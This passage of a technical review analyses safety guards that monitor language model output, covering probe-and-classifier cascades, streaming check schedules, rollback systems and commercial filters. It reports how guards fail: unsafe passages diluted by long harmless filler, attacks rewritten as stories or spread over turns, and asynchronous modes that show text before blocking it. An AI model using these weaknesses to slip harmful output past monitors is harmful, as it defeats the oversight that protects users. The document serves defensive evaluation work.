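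*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems. The first has separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. The second has a single text classifier that judges the output together with its prompt, which catches answers that look harmless on their own. The third adds a smaller text classifier in front of that one, and the fourth replaces the smaller classifier with the probe. The table gives the compute each system uses as a percentage of the first system's. Hired attackers tested the systems, and the third column shows how many of their attacks per million attempts got detailed answers to more than five of the target questions.

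| System | Relative computing cost | Serious failures per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In the third system, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055. This is about an eighth of the third system's total, which matches the reported figures.

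When an exchange is passed on for a second check, its final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). Of every 10,000 exchanges, about 550 get the second check and 5 would be refused. Anthropic measured these rates on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, running the system in the background without letting it block anything.

The fall in refusals is smaller than the published comparison suggests. Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of its first published system, but a later implementation of that first design had already reached 0.073%, and the third system refused slightly less than the final one. The failure rates are also based on few events. The final system had one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts and the third had five in 569,000, so the difference could easily be chance. The reduction in compute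 is much better established. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a method that made the final system answer all eight target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

These results cover a narrow set of weapons topics. A probe for a general policy, with categories such as self-harm and personal data, would face more ambiguous cases and probably raise more false alarms. PGuard, which covers a broad policy, flagged 4.4% to 5.4% of responses in a sample of WildChat. Its developers treat the sample as harmless, though some of it may not be.

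### Google's probes and long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tests probes on text far longer than the text they were trained on. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. The paper doesn't test them on responses, but pooling uses the same arithmetic for long responses as for long prompts.

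The attack prompts in training were under 10,000 tokens. The long test prompts contained whole software projects, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows selected results, and its last column combines errors from nine tests, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Combined error |
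|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long text | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 2.38% |
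| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 2.04% |

In the first two rows, the mean misses almost every long attack and the highest moving average raises many false alarms, as the worked example predicts. Attention probes raise no false alarms and miss 88% of attacks, which contradicts the paper's claim that they flag too much on long text.

The team designed two replacements, both of which first pass the activations through a small neural network. MultiMax has several scoring heads, each with its own learned weights. It takes the highest token score from each head and adds them up:

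score = Σ max over t of (v(j) · y(t)), summed over all heads j

Here y(t) is the processed activations at token t, and v(j) is the weights of head j. A single passage can trigger the guard however long the text is, but each additional head gives a stray token another chance to trigger it by mistake. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted mean within every 10-token window and uses the highest mean as its score. Tokens outside a window therefore can't dilute the signal inside it, and a single odd token usually isn't enough to trigger the probe. Google chose this design for its further experiments.

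The third new design came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. After trying about 2,500 probe designs, it also produced a form of maximum pooling.

Training on long text also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory. The new designs did nearly as well when trained only on short text. The choice of design also mattered more than the random starting point for training. The team trained each design from 100 starting points, and among the typical designs it highlighted, the gap between the best and worst was more than 13 times the gain from picking the best starting point.

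The rolling attention probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that a language model had rewritten as stories. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer of each, 14% and 21%. Google has since put probes of this kind into its public Gemini products.

### Choosing which cases get a second check

Google also tested a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and a prompted Gemini model decides the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash deciding about 8% of prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting also made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of Flash's cost. The margins of error overlap widely, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

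McKenzie and colleagues also treated the cases closest to the middle of the probe's ranking as uncertain. They sent these to a second guard and averaged the two scores. This helped even when the second guard was a small language model that did worse on its own than the probe. As at Anthropic, the probe and the second guard seem to make different mistakes.

Anthropic and PGuard's developers send only the cases that the probe flags to a second check. In one test of jailbreak prompts, adding a reasoning guard behind PGuard raised its average score from 95.2 to 96.7. PGuard flagged 0.215% of harmless responses from the Alpaca dataset, and the second check reduced that to 0.056%. A reasoning guard that takes several seconds is much more practical when it reads only about two responses in every thousand.

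The second guard in such a cascade can clear the probe's false alarms, but it can't catch harmful responses the probe missed because it never receives them. If the probe catches 90 of 100 harmful responses, the cascade catches 90 at most. Lowering the probe's threshold raises that limit but sends more traffic to the second guard, which uses more compute.

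## How often to check a streamed response, and what to do on a warning

An activation probe can score every token with almost no extra compute. A guard that reads the text is a separate model, so an operator has to decide whether to run it once at the end, after every fixed-size chunk of tokens, after every sentence or after every token.

### Two costs of checking often

A response-level guard normally judges a prefix by reading it from the beginning. If it checks an 8,000-token response every 32 tokens, it runs 250 times, first on 32 tokens, then on 64, and finally on all 8,000. In total it reads:

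32 × (1 + 2 + ... + 250) = 32 × 31,375 = 1,004,000 tokens

That is about 125 times the length of the response. If the guard checks a response of T tokens every c tokens, it reads roughly T²/(2c) tokens in total, so doubling the length of the response quadruples the reading.

Prefix caching avoids most of this repeated computation. The software that runs the guard stores intermediate results for text it has already processed, so it doesn't have to process that text again at the next check. Many templates, including Qwen3Guard-Gen's, put instructions after the conversation, and the guard still has to reprocess these at every check. The stored results also take up memory while the response streams.

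The other cost is false alarms. If each check on a harmless response has a probability p of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n checks is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.1% and 250 checks, this comes to about 22%. The table applies both calculations to an 8,000-token response. The caching column assumes the guard reads 100 tokens of closing instructions at each check.

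| Schedule | Checks | Tokens read without caching | Tokens read with caching | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1 | 8,000 | 8,100 | 0.1% |
| Every 250 tokens | 32 | 132,000 | 11,200 | 3.2% |
| Every 32 tokens | 250 | 1,004,000 | 33,000 | 22% |
| Every 10 tokens | 800 | 3,204,000 | 88,000 | 55% |
| Every token | 8,000 | 32,004,000 | 808,000 | 99.97% |

A token-level guard such as Qwen3Guard-Stream has no closing instructions, so it reads the 8,000 tokens once. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares its running time with that of Qwen3Guard-Gen, which reread the whole text so far after every 32 tokens. Stream's time grew almost in proportion to the length of the response, while Gen's grew much faster. Stream's growth wasn't exactly proportional, presumably because a language model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. With caching, Gen's time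 would have been closer to Stream's.

Real false alarm rates should be well below those in the last column because the checks are far from independent. The 200th check covers a prefix of 6,400 tokens, and the next covers the same tokens plus 32 more, so a guard that correctly passes the shorter prefix will usually pass the longer one. Errors therefore tend to cluster in a few responses that contain something misleading, such as a violent metaphor. If the guard got either every check on a response right or every check wrong, the false alarm rate would stay at 0.1% however often it checked. The true rate lies between 0.1% and the rate in the last column, and an operator can find it only by measuring it on long harmless responses.

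Clustered errors also weaken Qwen3Guard-Stream's rule of acting only after two flagged tokens in a row. If errors were independent, the rule would cut the chance of a false alarm over 8,000 tokens from 99.97% to about 0.8%. But a phrase that misleads the guard at one token will often mislead it at the next, so the rule probably helps much less.

### Checking at the end of each sentence

SentGuard, which Yu and colleagues released in June 2026, checks at sentence boundaries. The aim is to give the guard a complete thought to judge without making it wait for the whole response. A hidden buffer sits between the generating model and the user:

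1. The generating model writes into the buffer until it completes a sentence.
2. The guard judges the response up to that point. Meanwhile, the generating model writes the next sentence into the buffer.
3. If the verdict is safe, the system displays the sentence. If not, it intervenes before the user sees it.

The user therefore reads about one sentence behind the model. In this system, a "sentence" (more accurately, a chunk) is any stretch of text that ends in a comma, period, question mark or exclamation mark, and it averages about 10 tokens. The splitter makes no exception for decimals, web addresses or code, so it would cut "3.14" in two.

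Yu and colleagues trained the guard on StreamSafe, a dataset they built from about 8,900 full conversations. Some came from Aegis 2.0, and for the rest they wrote simulated harmful requests and had language models give both safe and unsafe answers. They then cut the responses into prefixes, which brought the total to about 61,500 examples. The method for choosing prefixes depends on the response:

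- From a safe response, they took one early prefix, no later than the sixth chunk, and the complete text. Both have the label "safe".
- For an unsafe response, annotations marked the first chunk with unsafe evidence. The team took up to two prefixes that end before this chunk and labelled them "safe". They took up to three that end at or just after it, along with the complete text, and labelled these "unsafe".

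Suppose an unsafe response has 20 chunks and the harm begins in the sixth. The guard would train on the prefix ending at chunk 5 and one earlier prefix as safe examples, and on the prefixes ending at chunks 6, 7, 8 and 20 as unsafe examples. This concentrates the training data around the start of the harm, where the guard's output should change from safe to unsafe.

Training covers safe responses less thoroughly. The guard never trains on the middle of a safe response, even though the middle makes up almost all of a long, harmless reasoning trace. Its training examples also stop at 2,048 tokens.

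Training had two stages. In the first, the guard learned to judge complete conversations. In the second, it learned from complete conversations and prefixes together, with this loss:

loss = L_full + 4 × L_prefix

Here L_full is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on complete conversations, and L_prefix is the same loss on prefixes. The guard writes its verdict before its evidence, so the system can act before the guard finishes writing. The verdict can be "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain", and the streaming tests counted "uncertain" as unsafe.

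SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two chunks, averaged over five benchmarks, and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. Training on prefixes seems to account for much of its speed. On WildGuard's test set, a version trained only on complete responses flagged 61.3% within two chunks, compared with 88.7% for the full version. Model size mattered little, as versions built on models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters all flagged between 89.5% and 89.8% of unsafe StreamSafe responses within two chunks.

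The gain from prefixes could still be just a shift in threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that it is more than that because it persists at later chunks, but a guard that flags more readily would also do better at every chunk. The published comparison of the two versions covers only detection, and comparing their false alarms would be more convincing.

The detection measure is also flawed because it counts chunks from the start of the response instead of from the onset of harm, and it includes flags raised before anything harmful has appeared. If a response turns harmful at the tenth chunk and the guard flags the second, that is scored as an early success. Some of SentGuard's early detections may therefore be guesses based on the prompt or the tone of the opening.

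### Are sentence checks better than token checks?

Yu and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that token-level guards are unstable and often raise false alarms. The table compares SentGuard with the eight-billion-parameter versions of Qwen's two guards. SentGuard's StreamSafe false alarm rate is inferred from its published average.

| Benchmark | False alarms: Gen | False alarms: Stream | False alarms: SentGuard | Found in two chunks: Gen | Found in two chunks: Stream | Found in two chunks: SentGuard |
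|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13.98% | 10.79% | 7.92% | 79.80% | 76.63% | 83.50% |
| SafeRLHF | 20.20% | 15.34% | 15.20% | 94.98% | 91.99% | 98.34% |
| XSTest | 5.16% | 3.80% | 4.62% | 91.03% | 89.74% | 92.31% |
| WildGuard test set | 7.93% | 4.00% | 4.49% | 71.48% | 52.82% | 88.73% |
| StreamSafe | 45.39% | 12.59% | 4.8% | 52.03% | 36.94% | 89.75% |
| Average | 18.5% | 9.3% | 7.4% | 77.9% | 69.6% | 90.5% |

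Qwen3Guard-Stream, the only token-level guard in the comparison, had fewer false alarms than Qwen3Guard-Gen on all five benchmarks and fewer than SentGuard on two. Its average false-alarm rate of 9.3% was lower than every response-level guard's, including WildGuard's 22.3% and Llama Guard 3's 22.9%. These results do not suggest that token-level judging makes a guard unusually prone to false alarms.

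Stream's weakness is late detection. On WildGuard's test set, its first flag came at chunk 13 on average, compared with chunk 8 for Gen. By the sixth chunk, it had caught 67% of unsafe responses and Gen had caught 80%. On StreamSafe, the gap in responses caught narrowed from 15 points at the second chunk to about 4 at the sixth. A guard with a higher threshold for flagging will produce fewer false alarms but later detections, so part of the difference between the two Qwen guards may come from their thresholds.

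SentGuard had both fewer false alarms and earlier detections than Stream on three of the five benchmarks, so its advantage isn't just a matter of threshold. But the test suits SentGuard, because every guard received the text one chunk at a time. SentGuard was trained that way, while Stream normally judges each token, which would give it more chances to detect harm early but also to raise false alarms. SentGuard's largest lead is also on StreamSafe, which comes from the same source as SentGuard's training data.

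The 7.41% false-alarm rate is for responses of about 16 chunks. If errors were independent, that would mean about 0.5% per check, and a harmless 8,000-token response with 800 checks would have a 98% chance of triggering a false alarm. Errors cluster, so 98% is far too high, but 7.41% on short text is already high for a consumer product, and longer text can only raise it.

### Can the guard keep up?

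Holding text back is tolerable only if the guard works quickly. Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying test responses, which averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks. A SentGuard call took 36 ms on average. If the generating model pauses for every check, the checks add 16 × 36 = 576 ms to the response. If it keeps writing while the guard works, they add:

(M − 1) × max(0, D − C) + D

M is the number of chunks, D is the time for one check, and C is the time the generating model takes to write a chunk. At 40 tokens a second, a 10-token chunk takes 250 ms to write, so the guard finishes each check long before the next chunk is ready. Only the last check adds delay, because the model has finished writing by then. That delay is 36 ms, the same as for a single check at the end, and it stays the same up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes about 31 ms, less than a check,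 and the delay rises to roughly 100 ms.

These figures are for the delay at the end of the response. At the beginning, the user sees nothing until the first chunk has been generated and checked, which takes about 290 ms at 40 tokens a second.

The calculation may not hold for long responses. The prefixes average 85 tokens in a 160-token response, but about 4,000 in an 8,000-token response. Suppose a check takes 30 ms plus 0.1 ms for every token the guard reads, which gives 38.5 ms for an 85-token prefix, close to the measured time. Without caching, a check would take longer than the 250 ms needed to write a chunk once the prefix passed 2,200 tokens, and the last check would take 830 ms. The guard would fall further behind with every chunk after that point, and the last chunk would reach the user nearly three minutes late.

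Caching would solve this problem because SentGuard's template puts almost all its instructions before the conversation. At each check, the guard would need to read only the new chunk and a short closing marker. Without caching, an operator could check less often as the response grows, but would have to hold back more text.

A token-level guard has to be faster still. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 ms per decision for the streaming guards they tested. By their figures, Llama 3 8B takes about 10 ms to generate a token and the 70-billion-parameter version about 100 ms. Even the slowest guard could therefore check each token before the next one appeared, though only barely for the smaller model.

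### Stopping, withholding and escalating

The simplest action after a warning is to stop the response, which saves the compute needed to generate the rest. In Yu and colleagues' tests, SentGuard stopped unsafe responses after 5% to 27% of their tokens, depending on the benchmark, saving 64 to 451 tokens per response. However, if the warning is a false alarm, the user loses the rest of a harmless answer. To soften this, the system can replace the rest with a refusal or instruct the generating model to continue with general safety information only. Yu and colleagues had SentGuard report the type of response and level of risk so that the system could choose among these actions.

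Stopping a response after a warning leaves the earlier text on the screen. The application can delete that text, but the user may have already read or copied it. The operator can instead hold text in a buffer until the guard has checked it. A larger buffer gives the guard more context, including what follows a suspicious phrase, before the user sees that phrase, but it also adds more delay.

A buffer also gives a slower second guard time to check a warning, as in a cascade. At 40 tokens a second, a 40-token buffer holds one second of text, which would be long enough for ARBITER, the reasoning guard that takes 0.66 seconds, to check whether the warning was a false alarm. The text would pause only if the second guard took longer than the buffer lasted.

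### Rolling back and trying again

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, describe a system that discards unsafe text and has the model write a replacement. It keeps the latest b tokens hidden and runs a guard on the whole response after every b/2 new tokens, so each token goes through about two checks before the user sees it. When the guard raises a warning, the system does the following:

1. It deletes the hidden tokens and returns the generating model to the state it was in before it wrote them.
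2. The model writes b new tokens, with some intervention to make them safer.
3. The guard checks the new text. If it raises another warning, the system repeats the process, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The team tested several interventions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using prompts from BeaverTails, a 40-token buffer and up to five attempts. A separate classifier measured the share of harmful responses, which was 12.28% with no protection. The quality score is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the response to one of its own. The wait is counted in tokens and includes the initial buffer.

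| Method | Harmful responses | Quality | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token, no rollback | 6.55% | 0.01 | Not reported |
| Rollback, then sample again | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66 tokens |
| Rollback, then contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 | 58 tokens |
| Rollback, then self-criticism | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57 tokens |

Contrastive decoding compares the model with an uncensored version of itself instructed to be harmful, and lowers the scores of tokens that the harmful version favours. Applying it at full strength to every token ruined the responses. Using it with rollback limited it to the few passages the guard had flagged and preserved most of the quality.

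Sampling again helped little, probably because the text before the buffer was already leading towards a harmful answer. Self-criticism did best overall. The model reviews the text it wrote and produces a short apology, which fills the new buffer and steers what follows. The user sees this apology, although Hu and colleagues describe the process as invisible to the user. After a false alarm, an unnecessary apology would interrupt a harmless answer. That is still better than blocking the response, so an operator can tolerate more false alarms with rollback than with stopping.

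Hu and colleagues also tested whether a larger buffer or more attempts made better use of the waiting time. With a 20-token buffer, extra attempts lowered the share of harmful responses to about 4.5% and then stopped helping. Larger buffers with a single attempt lowered it to about 1% at similar waits, probably because a longer rollback returns the model to a point before the response turned towards harm, rather than to the middle of a harmful sentence. Quality declined gradually with either method.

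To reduce the number of guard calls, the team tried a version that rolls back once, then applies the intervention to the rest of the response without further checks. With full-strength contrastive decoding, harmful responses fell to 3.54%, compared with 4.57% for repeated checks, and quality fell from 49.63 to 45.41. With weaker interventions, this version was less safe. Its reported wait of only 40 tokens seems to leave out the time needed to rewrite the deleted buffer.

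The Qwen team later used Qwen3Guard-Stream in CARE to protect Qwen3-4B, with the same buffer size and number of attempts. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B's two modes. Each safety score is the percentage of responses that a judge rated safe.

| | Answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | 47.5 → 85.7 | 43.8 → 72.0 |
| Safe, judged by WildGuard | 64.7 → 95.7 | 59.0 → 88.9 |
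| Average wait | 70 tokens | 101 tokens |

The protection worked less well when the model reasoned first, and the waits were longer. After the initial 40-token buffer, the average response needed about 0.75 rewritten buffers without reasoning and 1.5 with it. The Qwen team attributes the longer wait to the extra text, which gives the guard more chances to find something unsafe.

Late detection probably also contributed. In the Qwen team's timing test, Stream either missed or took more than 128 tokens to flag a third of the responses with reasoning traces. A 40-token rollback can't remove all the harmful text when it began 128 tokens earlier, and the user has already seen most of it. A buffer has to be at least as long as the guard's usual delay, which for this guard on reasoning traces would mean holding back several seconds of text.

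### What commercial services do

The main commercial services handle streaming differently, and some don't block streamed text at all. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* describes a service that runs Llama Guard 3 on prompts and responses. When a request to its gateway endpoints asks for streaming, the service holds back the whole response until the check finishes, then delivers it in one piece. On its general API, it checks a streamed response and logs the verdict, but the user receives the full text whatever the guard found. An operator who tested blocking only without streaming could easily miss this.

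Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two ways to filter streamed responses in Azure OpenAI. By default, the service checks each buffered chunk before releasing it. In the asynchronous mode, now available to all customers, text appears immediately, and Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the violation. That is roughly 250 tokens, or six seconds at 40 tokens a second. Microsoft recommends that applications using this mode delete the offending text from the user's screen. Customers pay for the tokens generated before the filter stops the response.

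Amazon Bedrock has the same two modes. AWS warns that the asynchronous one can't mask sensitive information such as names and account numbers, because the user may already have received the text.

| Service and mode | What the user sees during generation | After a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, general interface | All text, immediately | The service records the verdict |
| Cloudflare, gateway addresses | Nothing until the response is complete | The service can block the whole response |
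| Azure OpenAI, default | Chunks that have passed the filter | The service blocks the chunk and returns an error |
| Azure OpenAI, asynchronous | All text, immediately | The stream stops, within about 1,000 characters |
| Amazon Bedrock, synchronous | Chunks that have passed the filter | The service withholds the chunk |
| Amazon Bedrock, asynchronous | All text, immediately | The service blocks later chunks |

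Pricing and usage limits also affect how often operators check. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* gives the example of a coding assistant that writes functions of 5,000 characters. At the default interval of 50 characters, each function takes 100 checks. Amazon measures usage in units of 1,000 characters and rounds up, so a 50-character check counts the same as a 1,000-character check. With three kinds of safeguard on, each function uses 300 units. In the example, 15 developers working at once exceed their limit, and their code stops appearing halfway through.

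AWS recommends checking every 1,000 characters instead, which cuts the number of checks by a factor of 20. In synchronous mode, text from a model generating 40 tokens a second would then arrive in bursts about six seconds apart. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes the same trade-off for a gateway that passes model output to Amazon's service. Small buffers allow quicker rejection, while large ones need fewer calls. By default, Kong's gateway checks only the user's input.

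Some of AWS's sample code sends each 1,000-character piece to the guard separately. This keeps costs down because the guard reads each token only once, even without caching. But the guard judges each piece without the earlier ones, so it could miss an instruction that is dangerous only because of something several paragraphs before it.

For coding assistants, AWS goes further and suggests checking only when the user's request arrives, when the code is complete, and before the assistant writes it to a file. It advises skipping the intermediate reasoning, which it describes as temporary text that hasn't yet crossed a trust boundary. This makes sense for code, which does most of its damage when someone runs it, but not for a chatbot that displays its reasoning, because the user can read and act on a harmful passage as soon as it appears.

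## Why guards miss unsafe passages in long text

A check helps only if the guard notices the unsafe passage, however often the operator runs it. Guard benchmarks use short text. In each of the 17 public test sets that Chen and colleagues collected for *LongGuard*, the average response is at most about 270 words long, while a 6,000-token output with visible reasoning is roughly 4,500 words.

### A passage hidden in filler

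The LongGuard test starts from short prompts and responses already labeled safe or unsafe. Chen and colleagues surrounded each one with harmless filler and checked whether guards still classified it correctly. They varied the total length in eight steps from 256 to 32,768 words, and put the labeled text at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. The filler came from English Wikipedia, and the team ran several guards over every piece and discarded any that a guard flagged.

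The finished test has 30,400 texts, 17,600 of them unsafe. The team ran 13 guard models on it, two of them in both strict and loose mode, which makes 15 configurations. The table shows 11 of these.

| Guard | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% |
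| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 8B | 78.1% | 36.9% | 16.9% | 86.3% | 54.1% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 84.8% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, strict | 84.6% | 68.7% | 18.4% | 78.5% | 95.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 83.0% | 70.1% | 32.4% | 89.4% | 94.6% |
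| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | 77.2% | 23.6% | 14.6% | 89.3% | 98.9% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 88.4% | 63.3% | 44.5% | 81.5% | 89.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% |

The middle column matters most for reasoning models, because 4,096 words is close to the length of a 6,000-token output. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard-Gen are less than two points apart at 256 words but 66 points apart at 4,096, so an operator who compared them only on a short-text benchmark would not have seen the larger gap.

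A guard's type predicts little about how much its performance drops on long text. gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons before its verdict, had the smallest drop between the shortest and longest texts, at 15 points. Nemotron Reasoning, a small NVIDIA guard that also writes out a rationale, dropped 63 points. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which scores every token, dropped 66, more than any other configuration except WildGuard.

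Across all 15 configurations, unsafe recall fell by an average of 50 points, while safe recall changed by an average of only 1.3 points. (The paper describes this second change as a fall, but the figures in its table add up to a rise.) The average change in safe recall was small because it rose by 3 to 17 points in 11 configurations, where the guards called more of everything safe, and fell in the other four. At the longest length, the guards in those four didn't follow their own output format in 6.5% to 39.7% of cases, and the test counts malformed output as a wrong verdict. WildGuard and Nemotron Safety Guard v3 were the worst. An operator could treat malformed output as a warning, which would catch some of the unsafe texts but also block a great many safe ones.

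Guards also detected unsafe passages more often at the very start or end of a prompt than in the middle, with a gap of 31 points at 16,384 words. In responses, only passages at the start were easier to detect. This is a problem for streaming, because when a guard rereads a growing response, the newest text is always at the end, where detection is no better than in the middle.

### Dilution and sheer length

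Adding filler to an unsafe passage lengthens the text and shrinks the unsafe share of it. To separate these two effects, Chen and colleagues built a control by repeating the unsafe passage until it filled the target length, so that all of the text was unsafe.

Lengthening the text with filler reduced average unsafe recall from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768. Lengthening it with repetition reduced recall from 85.4% to 67.5%. These averages count each model once, with Qwen's guards in strict mode. Length alone therefore reduced recall by about 18 points, compared with a drop of about 51 points with filler, which suggests that dilution accounts for roughly two thirds of the loss with filler.

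The split is approximate. Repetition gives the guard hundreds of chances to detect the same passage, so the control may understate how much length hurts detection when a harmful passage appears only once. Text that says the same thing 300 times is also unusual, which may cause other errors. Some of the remaining loss comes from limits on input length. ShieldGemma's recall was zero at 16,384 words and beyond, far past the 8,000-token limit of its training.

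A second analysis supports this finding. Guards caught 83.5% of cases when the unsafe passage made up at least half of the response, but 33.6% when it made up less than 0.5%.

General language models not trained as guards have the same weakness. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models numbered lists of sentences and asked which ones were harmful. When they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, both recall and precision dropped. The models still estimated fairly well how many sentences were harmful, but they increasingly picked the wrong ones. They also found harm more reliably near the beginning of the list, and open abuse more reliably than implied abuse.

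Harmless text around an unsafe passage can make a guard miss it, even when the whole prompt is only about a thousand words long. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested guards on hateful passages, both alone and surrounded by harmless news text. Three generations of Llama Guard stopped nearly all of the passages when each stood alone, but far fewer when the news text was added. The drop was much smaller for OpenAI's moderation API, which shows that developers can reduce this dilution effect.

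### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues then looked inside six of the guards to see how filler changes a verdict. A language model builds its representation of each token by drawing on earlier tokens, and attention is the set of weights that decides how much it draws from each. Every layer of the model has many attention heads, each with its own weights. For one head, the weight on token j is:

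a(j) = exp(s(j)) / Σ exp(s(k)), summed over all tokens k

Here s(j) is a score for how relevant token j looks from the current position. The weights always add up to 1, so even a low-scoring filler token slightly reduces the weight on every other token.

If an unsafe passage has 100 tokens that each score 3, and every filler token scores 0, the passage gets 91% of the attention with 200 filler tokens, 25% with 5,900, and 5% with 40,000. Each unsafe token always gets 20 times as much attention as a filler token, but the passage's share shrinks as the number of filler tokens grows. Attention pooling in activation probes fails on long text for the same reason.

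The measurements follow three steps:

1. **Attention.** The team measured attention from the last token of the input, where the guard commits to its verdict. Between 256 and 32,768 words, the share going to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5, depending on the guard, and the share going to filler rose.
2. **Margin.** The margin is the guard's raw score for "unsafe" minus its raw score for "safe", so a positive margin means an unsafe verdict. On unsafe texts, the margins of all six guards shrank as filler grew, and for several guards many of them went below zero.
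3. **Verdict.** As margins crossed zero, recall fell.

In the control with the repeated passage, none of the three happened apart from the smaller drop in recall already described. Attention to the unsafe text rose, and the margins stayed roughly steady.

When the text grew 128-fold, attention to the unsafe passage fell only three- to fivefold, so the guards were still picking it out, but too weakly to flag it. The top 5% of attention heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, supplied 28% to 52% of all attention to the passage. The models the guards were built on already had nearly the same heads, and safety training strengthened those heads.

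Across 48 combinations of guard and length, attention correlated with margin (0.65) and margin with recall (0.83), even after adjusting for length. These correlations don't prove that attention affects margin or that margin affects recall, because something else about the guards could affect all three.

Two experiments that changed the guards' behaviour give firmer evidence. The first hid the filler, so that a guard could attend only to the unsafe passage and its own instructions. On texts of 8,192 words or more, recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When the experiment instead hid the passage and left filler of the same length visible, the guards flagged 24.0% of the texts, so the improvement did not come from shortening the input. The 24.0% is odd, though, because those guards had no unsafe passage to react to. Some of the flags on the full text may also be unrelated to the passage.

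In the second experiment, the team multiplied the selected heads' attention to the passage by 2, 4 and 8, and recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same increases in randomly chosen heads had no effect. The selected heads therefore do affect recall, but even the eightfold increase recovered less than a third as much recall as hiding the filler did.

### Checking the text in chunks

A straightforward remedy is to split the text into chunks, run the guard on each, and flag the whole text if the guard flags any chunk. A 150-word unsafe passage makes up 3% of a 4,500-word response but 59% of a 256-word chunk. The method requires no retraining and works on commercial guards whose internals the operator can't access.

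Chen and colleagues also tried sharpening attention in the selected heads inside the guard. Sharpening divides each relevance score by a number τ below 1 before the model computes the attention weights, which widens the gaps between scores. In the example above, τ = 0.5 would raise the passage's scores from 3 to 6. Its share of attention would rise from 25% to 87% with 5,900 tokens of filler, and from 5% to 50% with 40,000. Unlike the multipliers in the earlier experiment, sharpening can be applied without knowing where the unsafe passage is, but it requires access to the guard's model weights.

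In both cases the guard first judges the whole text, and an unsafe verdict is final. Otherwise, the system looks up the best setting for that guard, text length and text type (prompt or response), and the guard judges the text again. The team chose the settings using 70% of its own test data and then kept them fixed.

To test whether the remedies also worked on other data, the team used two sets of responses from reasoning models, one from Qwen and one from the developers of ReasoningShield, a guard for reasoning traces. Those responses average about 700 to 800 words, so the team padded them with Wikipedia text to between 1,000 and 16,000 words. Two more sets contain long prompts designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request. The table shows averages for six guards.

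| Test set | Measure | No remedy | Chunks | Sharpened heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongGuard's own test | F1 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen's reasoning outputs, lengthened | F1 | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
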